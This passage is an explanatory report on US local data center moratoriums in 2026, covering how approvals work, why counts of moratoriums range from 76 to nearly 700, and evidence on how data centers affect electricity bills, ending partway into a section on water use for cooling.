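# Local data center moratoriums in the United States, October 2026

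## What data centers are and how local governments control them

A data center moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting, reviewing or approving applications for new data centers. Cities and counties enact most moratoriums. By one news organization's count, nearly 500 American communities had paused, restricted or banned data centers by October 2026. Local governments mostly rely on their long-standing power to decide what owners may build on which land.

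A data center is a building full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models. Wiseman (2026), writing for Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, lists the main parts: racks of servers, cooling equipment, units that distribute power, and backup generators, typically diesel, for when the grid fails. About half of the electricity runs the computers, and most of the rest cools them. Data centers have been around for decades. They store photos, stream films and process online purchases. Some serve only the company that owns them. In a colocation data center, an operator rents space and equipment to many customers. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually for a single big technology company.

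AI has increased the scale of data centers because companies need large numbers of specialized chips to train a model and more to run it whenever someone sends a query, which the industry calls inference. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated that data centers used 4.7% of US electricity in 2024 and would use 11.8% in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. AI servers account for 55% of data centers' electricity use in the 2030 estimate. The report assumes that training's share of AI server power falls from about 35% to about 20% between 2024 and 2030, so most of the growth in AI servers' power use would come from people using AI rather than companies building it.

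Developers may not finish everything they announce. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a briefing for Congress, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that expected only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

### Size in megawatts

Developers and utilities state a data center's size in megawatts (MW), which measure how much power it can draw at one moment, not how much electricity it uses in a year. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Wiseman estimates that one megawatt from a continuously running power source supplies roughly 400 to 600 homes.

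Data center projects vary widely in size. In Denver, the colocation company CoreSite planned an 18 MW building, the first of three on a 15-acre city lot. Large projects now in the pipeline average 62 MW, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), compared with about 34 MW for a typical Virginia site at the end of 2024. Vantage Data Centers agreed to build a 1.3 GW campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin (The Daily Reporter, 2025). The acreage for the mid-sized project below is based on 0.5 to 1.5 acres per megawatt, the range for recent projects in Central Pines Regional Council's *Defining Data Centers* (2026).

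| Project | Power | Physical size | Homes on the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small urban site (CoreSite, first building) | 18 MW | 170,000 square feet | 7,000–11,000 |
| Mid-sized site (average large project in the pipeline) | 62 MW | about 30–90 acres | 25,000–37,000 |
| Hyperscale campus (Vantage, Port Washington) | 1,300 MW | four buildings, 2.5 million square feet | 520,000–780,000 |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the largest operating AI site it tracks, in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW in November. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

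A data center can have several megawatt figures. Epoch AI ranks sites by IT power, the capacity for the computing hardware alone. Cooling and other systems raise peak power by a factor of about 1.2 for the big technology companies and 1.4 for others. The grid connection is the maximum a developer requests from the utility, and it includes safety margins. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only around half of that capacity. CoreSite's 18 MW refers to IT power, so at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 the building could draw about 25 MW at peak. A moratorium with a 20 MW threshold would cover the building if the ordinance counted peak power, but not if it counted only IT power.

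"Hyperscale" is also unreliable as a legal term. Lawson and colleagues define it as at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, but CoreSite's "small" building has 17 times that floor area. Jackson and Bernard (2026) note in *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* that New York's statewide pause applies at 50 MW and above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, found no uniform definition across 42 local measures. Some go by floor area, and others by electricity or water use.

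### One project through its approvals

A data center needs approval from several bodies. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists a local land authority, building and fire officials, an electric supplier and half a dozen state bodies, many of them working at the same time. The Vantage campus in Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan, is a good example to follow because the city published the project's dates.

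Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a firm that prepares sites for data centers, already had nearly all of the 1,900 acres under contract when the council voted to annex about a third of them, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. A city can refuse to annex land even though it can't block a private land sale, and this project needed several annexations.

Port Washington's main decision was about zoning. McElfish (2024), in slides for the Environmental Law Institute, describes three ways a project can be approved under a zoning code. If the project is allowed "by right", staff check it against existing standards and approve it if it complies. Other projects need a special exception, which requires a public hearing, or a rezoning, which changes the law itself. Port Washington used rezoning. According to the City of Port Washington, the council created a zoning district for data centers on April 15, 2025,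 and amended its long-range plan for the site on May 20. On August 19 it held hearings and voted on further annexation and rezoning. It also unanimously approved a development agreement, in which Vantage agreed to pay for $175 million of infrastructure up front and recover the money through a special tax district.

A council has wide discretion to reject a rezoning or decline such a contract. It has very little over a by-right project, because staff must approve any project that meets the standards, however many neighbors object. The council's remaining option is to change the standards or suspend them with a moratorium.

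The site plan fixes where buildings, roads, drainage and screening go. Port Washington's Plan Commission approved Vantage's on August 28, nine days after the council's votes. A commission can demand changes or reject a plan that breaks the rules, but it has little room to refuse the use once the land has the right zoning. The local process, from the council's first work session on January 7 to the approved site plan, took less than eight months. Rodgers Consulting's *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart for Maryland, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning, 12 to 18 for a preliminary plan and 6 to 9 for the site plan, so a county there may have years to change its mind.

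The building permit is a technical check against construction and fire codes, and in Maryland it takes one to two months. Utah generally leaves it to local officials. In Wisconsin, a state department reviews the building plans, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *The Public Service Commission and Data Centers*. Officials can reject an unsafe design, but they ordinarily can't reject a sound one just because the council has turned against data centers, unless the council has passed a moratorium or a new rule that also applies to building permits.

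Local governments have little control over a data center's grid connection, though a city that owns its electric utility has more. Most data centers buy power from the local utility, which studies whether the new demand would strain the system in its few peak hours each year. If it would, the data center must wait for new lines or power plants. In Wisconsin, the Public Service Commission, the state utility regulator, decides on new transmission lines. The City of Port Washington told residents that it had no role in choosing routes, and its mayor could only write to the commission to support an alternative route.

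Water service is different because the city often sells it. Port Washington agreed to supply up to 1.2 million gallons a day if needed, although officials expected the campus to average 22,000, according to Ozaukee Press' *Commission expands Port data center work hours*. The council also adopted an amendment to its sewer service area, and the city then sought state approval for the sewer extensions. A government that runs the water system can bargain over volume and price and can sometimes decline to extend the pipes, but a county usually can't do either if its residents buy water from a separate district.

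The state issues air permits, which data centers need mainly because of their backup generators. The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Port Washington Data Center Proposal* lists air, stormwater and wetland approvals for the campus, and the department granted the wetland exemptions only in December 2025. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Port Washington Residents Urge DNR, Deny Air Quality Permits for Data Center* (2026) reported that residents urged the department to deny the air permits in April 2026. Construction of the campus, by then a $15 billion project, had already begun, and the city's chances to refuse the first phase had ended in August 2025. Voters later passed a measure, with 66% of the vote, that requires their approval before the city offers tax incentives to a data center developer.

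A local government's control over this sequence depends on its state. The National Association of Counties (NACo 2026) lists zoning, conditional permits, site plan review and development agreements as the usual county tools, and warns that some states limit them or make counties share them. Localities have broad power to govern themselves under "home rule", but only the powers the state grants under "Dillon's Rule". Wiseman notes that many localities in Dillon's Rule states still write detailed land-use codes. State law also governs whether and how a council may pass a moratorium. West Virginia has taken decisions on certified "high impact" data centers away from local governments, and in Utah a state military development authority controls land use inside its project areas.

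### Moratorium, ban, refusal and zoning rule

News coverage often conflates several measures that have different effects. A moratorium suspends decisions for a set period without changing the underlying rules. Minneapolis adopted a six-month moratorium with an exception for downtown, and Seattle's runs through June 2027. When a moratorium expires, the old code applies again unless the council has replaced it.

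A ban has no end date. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved one on June 2, 2026, with 86% of the vote. The Federation of American Scientists calls it the first ban on data center construction enacted by local voters in the United States.

A local government can refuse a single project without changing its rules. Caledonia, Wisconsin, denied a zoning change that Microsoft needed, and the company backed off, according to Route Fifty's *Wisconsin residents look for more input from state on mushrooming data centers* (2025). The next developer would face the same zoning code.

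Permanent zoning rules usually allow data centers with conditions. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else, now requires a special exception for them in most of its industrial districts, so proposals there go to a hearing instead of to staff for approval.

A measure's legal label doesn't always match its effect. New Orleans used an interim zoning district to bar data centers citywide for at least a year, which is effectively a moratorium. Many places also use more than one measure in turn. The Federation of American Scientists describes a common sequence in which local governments first pause data centers, then classify them as an industrial use that needs a special permit. Its non-exhaustive list of 42 local actions includes 14 moratoriums and 23 zoning ordinances.

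### Why the decision fell to local governments in 2026

Of those 42 actions, 33 date from 2026. Part of the reason is that nobody above the local level was answering residents' question of whether a particular data center should go up near them. The federal government was promoting construction, and its main promise to households, a pledge by technology companies to pay for their own power, has no enforcement mechanism, as Lawson and colleagues point out. States regulate separate aspects of data centers, such as power and water. In Wisconsin, one agency approves power plants and transmission lines, another handles water rules and air permits, and no state office is responsible for looking at all the issues data centers raise, according to News From The States. Brett Korte, an attorney at the advocacy group Clean Wisconsin, said in a statement to the Wisconsin Examiner that the state had "no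 overarching plan" to keep data centers from harming communities. New York and Texas ordered statewide pauses, but not until July and August. Meanwhile, projects were moving to places with less experience handling them. Wiseman cites Pew Research Center figures that put 87% of existing data centers in urban areas and 67% of planned ones in rural areas. Many local codes had never defined a data center, so councils that received an application had to decide how to classify the project before they could decide whether to allow it.

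## How many communities had paused data centers by October 2026

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban on data centers by October 7, 2026, according to *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026), an investigation by Denver7, the Scripps television station in Denver. The source of the data behind that figure is unclear. Other counts from 2026 range from 76 to nearly 700, largely because the people compiling them counted different things.

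A reasonable estimate is that around 500 local governments had restricted data centers in some way by autumn 2026. Probably far fewer moratoriums were in force on any given day, because many of the counts also include permanent bans, zoning rules, proposals or pauses that had ended.

### Growth during 2026

The US Data Center Moratorium Tracker listed eight moratoriums in May 2025 and 78 a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*. The article lists 50 of the 78 as active pauses and four as permanent bans. The rest were proposed, under discussion or expired. The article's headline uses a different figure, 69.

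The count rose fastest in the summer. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports that The Information, a technology news site, had found more than 300 temporary and permanent measures by late June, the vast majority enacted in 2026. *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in* (Stan, 2026) puts the site's total above 500 by early August, with more than 150 local bans in July alone. June's total and July's new bans add up to only about 450, so some of the increase may be older measures that the site found late.

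Stan also cites a separate review by Heatmap News, which found over 530 restrictive local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them since June 1. That implies there were about 340 at the start of June and that the number grew by more than half in roughly ten weeks. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported on August 5 that at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Most of these measures were pauses to give officials time to write standards, and few were outright bans.

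Denver7's October figure is slightly lower than the August figures. That isn't good evidence that communities were repealing their measures, because Denver7 described places that had passed a moratorium or a ban, while Heatmap's review covered restrictive laws more broadly.

Part of the growth came from places with no data center proposal. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium in August because developers had approached nearby communities. One proposal can therefore lead to moratoriums in several places, so the number of moratoriums is a poor guide to the number of projects they stop.

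The Information found that most of the measures were in the Midwest and South. In Georgia, almost 40 local governments had approved some form of moratorium by August, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) reports that only a quarter of the measures it examined were in rural areas, although developers plan to put about two-thirds of new data centers there. Tilton suggests that metropolitan areas may be ahead because they have hosted data centers for longer.

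### Why the counts differ

The largest total, Tilton's nearly 700 entries, also has the loosest criteria. The entries come from FracTracker Alliance, an organization that maps oil, gas, petrochemical and data center development. Its list includes zoning updates and other protective ordinances as well as moratoriums and bans. About 16% of the entries hadn't been enacted, which leaves a little under 590 that had.

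Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* describes the 530 laws Heatmap counted as ones that "ban or restrict" data centers. The count could therefore include zoning rules that allow data centers under strict conditions. Local governments have passed many such rules. According to Route Fifty, the National League of Cities found at least 28 cities and counties with data center ordinances, including changes to zoning and development laws.

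In October, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis used a figure of more than 300 local moratoriums when it checked which planned projects they would delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That figure may differ from the August totals partly because it leaves out permanent bans and zoning rules or comes from an older list.

Some counts include proposals as well as enacted measures. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reported at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums and bans that California communities had passed or proposed since June. Even a resolution that passes may not pause development. In August, for example, the city council in Jefferson, Texas, unanimously adopted a resolution that opposed data center development and called for further consideration of its effects.

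The National League of Cities counted 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a moratorium or permanent ban. It lists three places where the attempt failed: Cheyenne, Wyoming; Gardner, Kansas; and Pulaski County, presumably the one in Arkansas (Route Fifty puts it in Alaska, which has no counties). *Colorado communities split on data center boom* (Axios, 2026) reports that Aurora, Colorado, also rejected a moratorium. The league's total is low mainly because its list is incomplete. It found at least 10 jurisdictions in North Carolina that had proposed or adopted a moratorium. *Data center moratorium fever for NC local governments* (Thomae, 2026) had already reported in June that dozens there had passed one within six months.

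Expired pauses are harder to remove from a count, because someone has to keep checking each one. Of the 222 measures in the April version of the *Moratorium Nation* dataset (Bommarito, 2026), 148, or two thirds, were in force, 24 were pending or proposed, and 50 had expired or been replaced or rescinded. The share may differ for data centers, because the dataset also includes pauses on solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, some of them from 2018. But most moratoriums run for 6 to 12 months, so many of those passed in early 2026 would have reached their original end dates by October.

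The counts also use different units. Heatmap counted laws and The Information counted jurisdictions, so a city that passed a pause and later a ban could appear twice in Heatmap's total and once in The Information's. Including both a county and a city inside it isn't necessarily double counting. Larimer County, Colorado, for example, paused applications only in its unincorporated area, the land outside any city or town. Bommarito's dataset also has two rows that aren't individual places. One groups other reported moratoriums in Michigan, and the other groups proposed or rejected pauses in Maryland.

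There is no complete official register of moratoriums. The Information worked from legal documents and local news reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*. Bommarito used AI agents to collect about 4,400 documents. The Rockefeller Institute asks readers of its *New York State Data Centers & Legislation Dashboard* to report missing or inaccurate entries. Counts that depend on local news probably miss some votes in small places without a newspaper.

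| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Total | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bommarito | 222 | Moratoriums on data centers and several energy uses, including proposed and expired ones |
| Spring | US Data Center Moratorium Tracker | 78 | Active, permanent, proposed and expired measures |
| June | The Information | 300+ | Temporary and permanent measures since 2023 |
| August | National League of Cities | 76 | Moratoriums and permanent bans, adopted or attempted |
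| August | The Information | 500+ | Jurisdictions that ban or restrict new data centers |
| August | Heatmap News | 530+ | Local laws that ban or restrict data centers |
| August | FracTracker Alliance | Nearly 700 | Bans, moratoriums, zoning updates and other ordinances, 84% of them enacted |
| October 7 | Denver7 | Nearly 500 | Towns, cities and counties that passed a moratorium or ban |
| October 18 | SemiAnalysis | 300+ | Local construction moratoriums |

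It helps to include the date and definition when citing one of these totals, for example in the findings of an ordinance. None of the August counts supports the claim that "more than 500 communities have moratoriums."

### Votes in October and early November

The Memphis City Council passed a 135-day moratorium by 7–5 on October 20, after a proposed 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). The council in Georgetown, Kentucky, extended its moratorium while it considered restrictions and a possible ban on hyperscale data centers, according to *Another Kentucky city puts pin in data centers* (Czar, 2026).

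Edmond, Oklahoma, and Boise, Idaho, paused data centers in the week after the November 3 elections. Boise had no applications for what its mayor called "mega data centers", so its moratorium was precautionary.

| Place | Date and vote | Result | What it covers | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | October 20, 7–5 | Enacted for 135 days | Data centers; the draft law was concerned with large ones | In force until about March 4, 2027 |
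| Georgetown, Kentucky | Late October, unanimous | Extended | Data centers in the city | In force through June 30, 2027 |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | November 9, 5–0 | Extended | Rezoning and building permit applications to build, expand or operate data centers | In force until June 30, 2027 |
| Boise, Idaho | November 10 | Enacted with immediate effect | "Mega data centers" within city limits | In force since November 10 |

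The last column is based on the terms each council approved, with Memphis's 135 days counted from the vote. A later repeal, extension or court order would change it.

Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month moratorium in August, so it was due to end in December. On November 9, after more than three hours of discussion, the city council sent part of its proposed zoning rules back to the planning commission. That left only a few weeks to finish the rules or extend the moratorium.

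Greenwood cites Ballotpedia's count of at least 50 local ballot measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. Voters favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 measures decided by November 4. These results can't simply be added to the number of moratoriums, because in some cases voters were rejecting proposals that would have encouraged development.

### Checking whether a moratorium is in force

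A tracker is a good place to start, but anyone deciding on an application or planning to file one needs the local government's own documents. Checking them takes five steps.

1. Find the adopted ordinance or resolution and the minutes of the vote. A document on a city's website may be only a draft. Memphis posted a draft of its moratorium, for instance, and a reader would need the minutes to know that the council had rejected 18 months and settled on 135 days.

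2. Work out the end date. Charlotte, North Carolina, approved a 150-day moratorium on June 8, so it would have run out around November 5 unless the council extended it. The ordinance should specify whether the period starts on the day of the vote or on a later effective date.

3. Look for later votes. Larimer County's *Data Center Regulations*, an official web page, gives the adoption date of January 27, 2026, the hearing on February 9 at which commissioners extended the pause, and the new end date of August 25. Someone consulting it after August would still need to find out what the commissioners did next. A pause can also end early. Logan County, Colorado, lifted its moratorium after adopting regulations, according to Pagosa Daily Post's *How to View Denver’s Proposed Moratorium on Data Centers*.

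4. Check that the moratorium applies to the site and to the type of application. Larimer County's wouldn't apply inside a city, and Charlotte's didn't affect existing projects. The clerk or planning department can usually settle this, and it is worth getting the answer in writing.

5. Check for a state pause. New York's covers environmental permits and runs for a year from July 14, while the one in Texas has no fixed end date. A large project in either state could still be stuck after the local moratorium expired.

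## Checking the claims about electricity supply and bills

Data centers can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on whether they pay less or more than they cost to serve. Up to 2024, inflation-adjusted rates generally fell in the states where electricity demand grew fastest. Since mid-2025, data centers have added billions of dollars to costs in PJM, the grid region covering much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. A single project has little effect on regional power prices, so a council that cites bills in a moratorium's findings has a better case if it points to the cost of serving a particular project.

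### How much electricity a 75 MW data center uses

A 75 MW data center running at 80% of its capacity uses as much electricity as about 50,000 average US homes. It draws 60 MW on average, which comes to about 526,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) over the 8,760 hours in a year. The US Energy Information Administration puts average household use at about 10,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 10.5 MWh, a year.

The 80% figure is an assumption. If 75 MW is the size of the grid connection, and data centers use about half of that capacity, as Smith and colleagues estimate, the site would use 329,000 MWh a year, as much as about 31,000 homes. Wiseman's ratio of 400 to 600 homes per megawatt would give 30,000 to 45,000 homes. That ratio probably allows for homes drawing more power at busy times than on average.

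Many such projects are arriving at once. Researchers expect data centers to account for more than 40% of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

### How a data center can raise other customers' bills

If a new data center would push peak demand beyond what existing plants and lines can handle, the utility has to build or buy more capacity. It then asks its regulator to let it recover the cost through rates, usually over decades and with a return for its investors.

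The regulator decides how to divide that cost. It can fairly easily charge a data center for a substation that serves nobody else. The cost of a high-voltage line that also serves other customers usually goes into a shared pool, so households can end up paying for part of a line that nobody would have built without the data center. Households may also have to cover any unpaid costs if the developer cancels or uses less power than it reserved. In PJM, the rules are still in dispute. Consumer advocates from five states said in July that a federal order on large customers didn't address who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

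Data centers also affect the wholesale prices that utilities pay for power. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first and add more expensive ones as demand rises. The most expensive plant they need sets the price for everyone buying in that hour, so bills can rise even where the local utility has built nothing new.

Some regions also pay power plants to be available, separately from paying for the electricity they produce. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, does this through capacity auctions:

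1. PJM forecasts peak demand, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve margin.
2. Owners of power plants offer capacity at a price.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity or reaches a price cap. Every accepted plant in an area gets the same price.
4. Utilities and other power suppliers pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

When PJM adds data centers to its forecast, it has to buy more capacity. That can raise the price of all the capacity it buys, including what existing customers already needed. This can happen years before anyone builds the data centers.

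### How a data center can lower bills

A utility has to pay for its poles, wires and power plants regardless of how much electricity it sells, so a large new customer can share those fixed costs.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 2 million MWh a year, so it needs 5 cents from each kWh to cover them. The 75 MW data center adds 526,000 MWh of sales. If the utility can serve it with existing equipment, the fixed cost per kWh falls to about 4 cents. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on plants and lines, the fixed cost per kWh rises to about 5.5 cents. It stays at 5 cents if the new costs are about $26 million a year.

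That calculation assumes that the data center pays the same 5 cents per kWh as everyone else, but large customers usually pay lower rates than households. If the data center contributed only 2 cents per kWh, or about $10.5 million a year, other customers would benefit only if it added less than that to annual fixed costs. The average rate across all customers could therefore fall while household rates rose.

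### What studies of past rates found

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that data centers have lowered rates. It covers state-level rates and data center growth from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which electric utilities largely fund.

Simply comparing states could be misleading because developers may choose places where power is already cheap. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, the plan affects electricity prices only through its influence on where data centers went.

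Researchers found that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 0.4%. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160% between 2019 and 2024, which implies a rate reduction of about 6%. The researchers used a highway plan to predict data center growth. The plan is a fairly weak predictor, but a statistical test designed for that problem still ruled out a price increase. Highways also shaped where industry went, which could have affected electricity costs in other ways. A state average can also hide an increase at one utility.

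Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found a similar pattern for demand growth of all kinds. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted rates fell in the states where demand grew most and generally rose in states where it shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. Watten and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't establish that the growth caused the lower rates.

However, at least one study, a Georgia Tech working paper, found a small average increase in rates in some US counties after their first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). E3, a consultancy, says more research is needed to estimate the effect of today's large data center clusters.

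Data centers also aren't the only reason rates rise. In California, average prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024, largely because of wildfire costs, and the state had little data center growth relative to its demand. In Virginia, data centers use over 20% of the electricity, but rate increases were close to the national average.

### What data centers have added to costs in PJM

The capacity price in PJM rose more than ninefold between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 delivery years, which run from June to May. The prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column comes from the July edition of the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

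| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Capacity bought times price | Data center load in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's $16.4 billion total to data centers. Over the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the total. Utility Dive reported that in the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers was for ones that developers hadn't built yet.

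The $29.4 billion isn't the amount customers will pay. PJM notes that some utilities own plants or have contracts that protect them from auction prices. Most of the money is also for future years, so it can't explain bills residents have already received.

The August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) is more useful for current costs. Wholesale power in PJM cost $116.53 per MWh from January through July 2026, up from $79.57 a year earlier. Without data centers' effect on capacity costs, it would have cost $106.05. The difference of $10.48 is 9% of the total, or about 1 cent per kWh. This would add about $110 a year to an average household's bill if its supplier passed on the full amount.

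Even if all of that $10.48 were new in 2026, it would account for less than 30% of the year's increase. Most of the increase came from the price of energy. The largest contributor in the first half of the year was a set of penalty prices that PJM applies when too much power flows over a line, which happened often during a winter storm in January. However, Utility Dive (2026) notes that the 9% excludes any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices, so the total effect of data centers could be larger.

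PJM also has a supply problem. Its July auction reached the price cap and still left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement. PJM says it may still be able to serve everyone, but with smaller reserves and more risk. It blamed a similar shortfall in the previous auction on supply chain problems and a surge in data center load.

Some of the demand behind that shortfall may never appear. PJM had planned to buy an extra 6,800 MW to fill the gap. After utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the purchase could be as small as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). State consumer advocates and the market monitor then asked PJM to postpone its December capacity auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, November 19, 2026, *PJM urged to delay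 base capacity auction*).

### Why the findings differ by region and period

The national studies and the PJM figures mostly cover different years. Watten and colleagues' data end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Meeting new demand costs little while a grid has spare capacity and can easily add more, but it becomes expensive when developers want power faster than anyone can build plants and lines. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result.

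How a shortage affects bills also depends on market rules. In a region with a capacity auction, a shortage can quickly raise the price customers pay for capacity from every plant, old or new. Where a utility owns its plants and a state regulator sets rates based on their cost, a shortage doesn't raise the price of existing plants in the same way. Customers there face more risk from new construction that turns out to be unnecessary. The $29.4 billion figure is therefore not evidence about local bills outside PJM.

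Texas has no capacity auction, but its wholesale prices can rise steeply when supply is short. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs...* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modeled what would happen if developers built all 371 data center projects announced in Texas, totaling 38.9 GW, by 2030. It estimated that residential costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kWh from May through October, or about $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. This estimate uses 2023 weather; with other years' weather, the increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents.

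Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. The increase fell to 0.92 cents when the model allowed new gas plants beside the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when data centers did not share transmission costs. In this model, where companies can build power plants affects households more than how regulators divide transmission costs.

The full 38.9 GW is unlikely to open on schedule, but cancellations might limit the increase less than residents expect. With a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase was still about 60% as large as with the full load.

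The location of new demand greatly affects reliability. Without new infrastructure, adding 5 GW of demand in Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours unmet over the season. Adding the same amount in Childress, where the grid is weakly connected, left more than 500 times as much unmet. A regional forecast therefore can't show whether the grid can serve a particular site.

### Large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff is a set of rates and contract terms for very large electricity customers, meant to keep the cost of serving them off other customers' bills. It typically requires a minimum payment, a long contract, a deposit and a fee for leaving early.

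Ohio's utility regulator approved a data center tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years including a ramp-up period. A data center that reserved 75 MW would pay for about 64 MW even if it used only 40 MW. The requirement discourages developers from reserving more than they need and protects other customers if a project turns out smaller than planned.

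A tariff like this works best for costs that the utility can trace to one customer. It doesn't stop data centers from pushing up regional wholesale prices. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that, under PJM's current rules, technology companies can't keep their pledge to pay for their own power. He wants data centers to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction.

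PJM said the success of its plan for the extra purchase also depended on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Federal regulators approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

### What a city can and can't fix

State regulators set the rates of investor-owned utilities, which serve most Americans. A city can't write a large-load tariff for one of these utilities, change how the utility divides costs among its customers, or keep data centers out of a regional demand forecast. A city that owns its electric utility can usually set rates and contract terms itself. The elected boards of electric cooperatives generally set theirs.

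A local moratorium also has little effect on wholesale electricity prices. In Zhou and colleagues' model, 5 GW of new demand raised average wholesale prices by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh at all six locations tested, as long as companies built the plants and lines to serve it. If the effect is proportional to demand, a 75 MW data center would add about 7 cents per MWh, or less than $1 a year for an average household. Residents would pay about the same amount if the developer moved to another town on the same grid. The combined effect of hundreds of projects can be large, but one council controls very little of it.

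Councils have more influence over local costs. They can require a developer to submit the utility's study and a signed service agreement before a rezoning hearing, and they can negotiate payments for public infrastructure, as Port Washington did with Vantage. They can also ask to take part when the state regulator considers the utility's rates or its contract with the data center. A moratorium can give a council time for these steps, but it doesn't stop the state's proceedings, so the council needs to find out when the regulator will decide.

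### Questions for the utility

An official should ask for written answers, with the assumptions behind any forecast.

1. How much power has the developer reserved, how much does the utility expect it to use at peak, and how much over a year?
2. Has the utility finished its study of this site? If so, which new lines, substations or power plants does the project need, and when would they be ready?
3. What will each item cost, and how much of that will the data center pay? How much will go into rates that other customers share?
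4. What would residential rates be, in cents per kWh, with the project and without it? An average across all customers isn't enough, because it can hide an increase for households.
5. Does a large-load tariff apply to a project of this size? What are its minimum payment, contract length, deposit and exit fee?
6. Who pays for the new equipment if the data center uses half the power it reserved or closes after five years?
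7. How much of the utility's power comes from its own plants and long-term contracts, and how much does it buy at market prices? If it's in a region with a capacity auction, how much of that cost reaches households?
8. Will the data center have to reduce its use or run its own generators during a shortage? Does the utility's reliability study assume that it will?
9. Which state proceedings will decide these matters, and what is the deadline for the city to take part?

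## Checking the claims about water, noise and air pollution

One data center has little effect on regional power prices, but it can strain a town's water system, keep neighbors awake or pollute the air nearby. The evidence for these harms is uneven. Companies and water utilities publish usable figures on water. Satellites have measured a large rise in air pollution around the gas turbines that power an xAI data center in Memphis. There are many noise complaints and readings, but no peer-reviewed measurements from a US hyperscale site.

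### How cooling uses water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which a data center removes in two stages. First, air or liquid carries the heat away from the servers. The liquid usually circulates in a closed loop, which consumes almost no water. Then the building releases the heat outdoors. A cooling tower does this by evaporating water. A dry cooler blows outdoor air over coils, much like a car radiator, and needs no water. Some sites use dry coolers most of the year and add evaporation on hot days.

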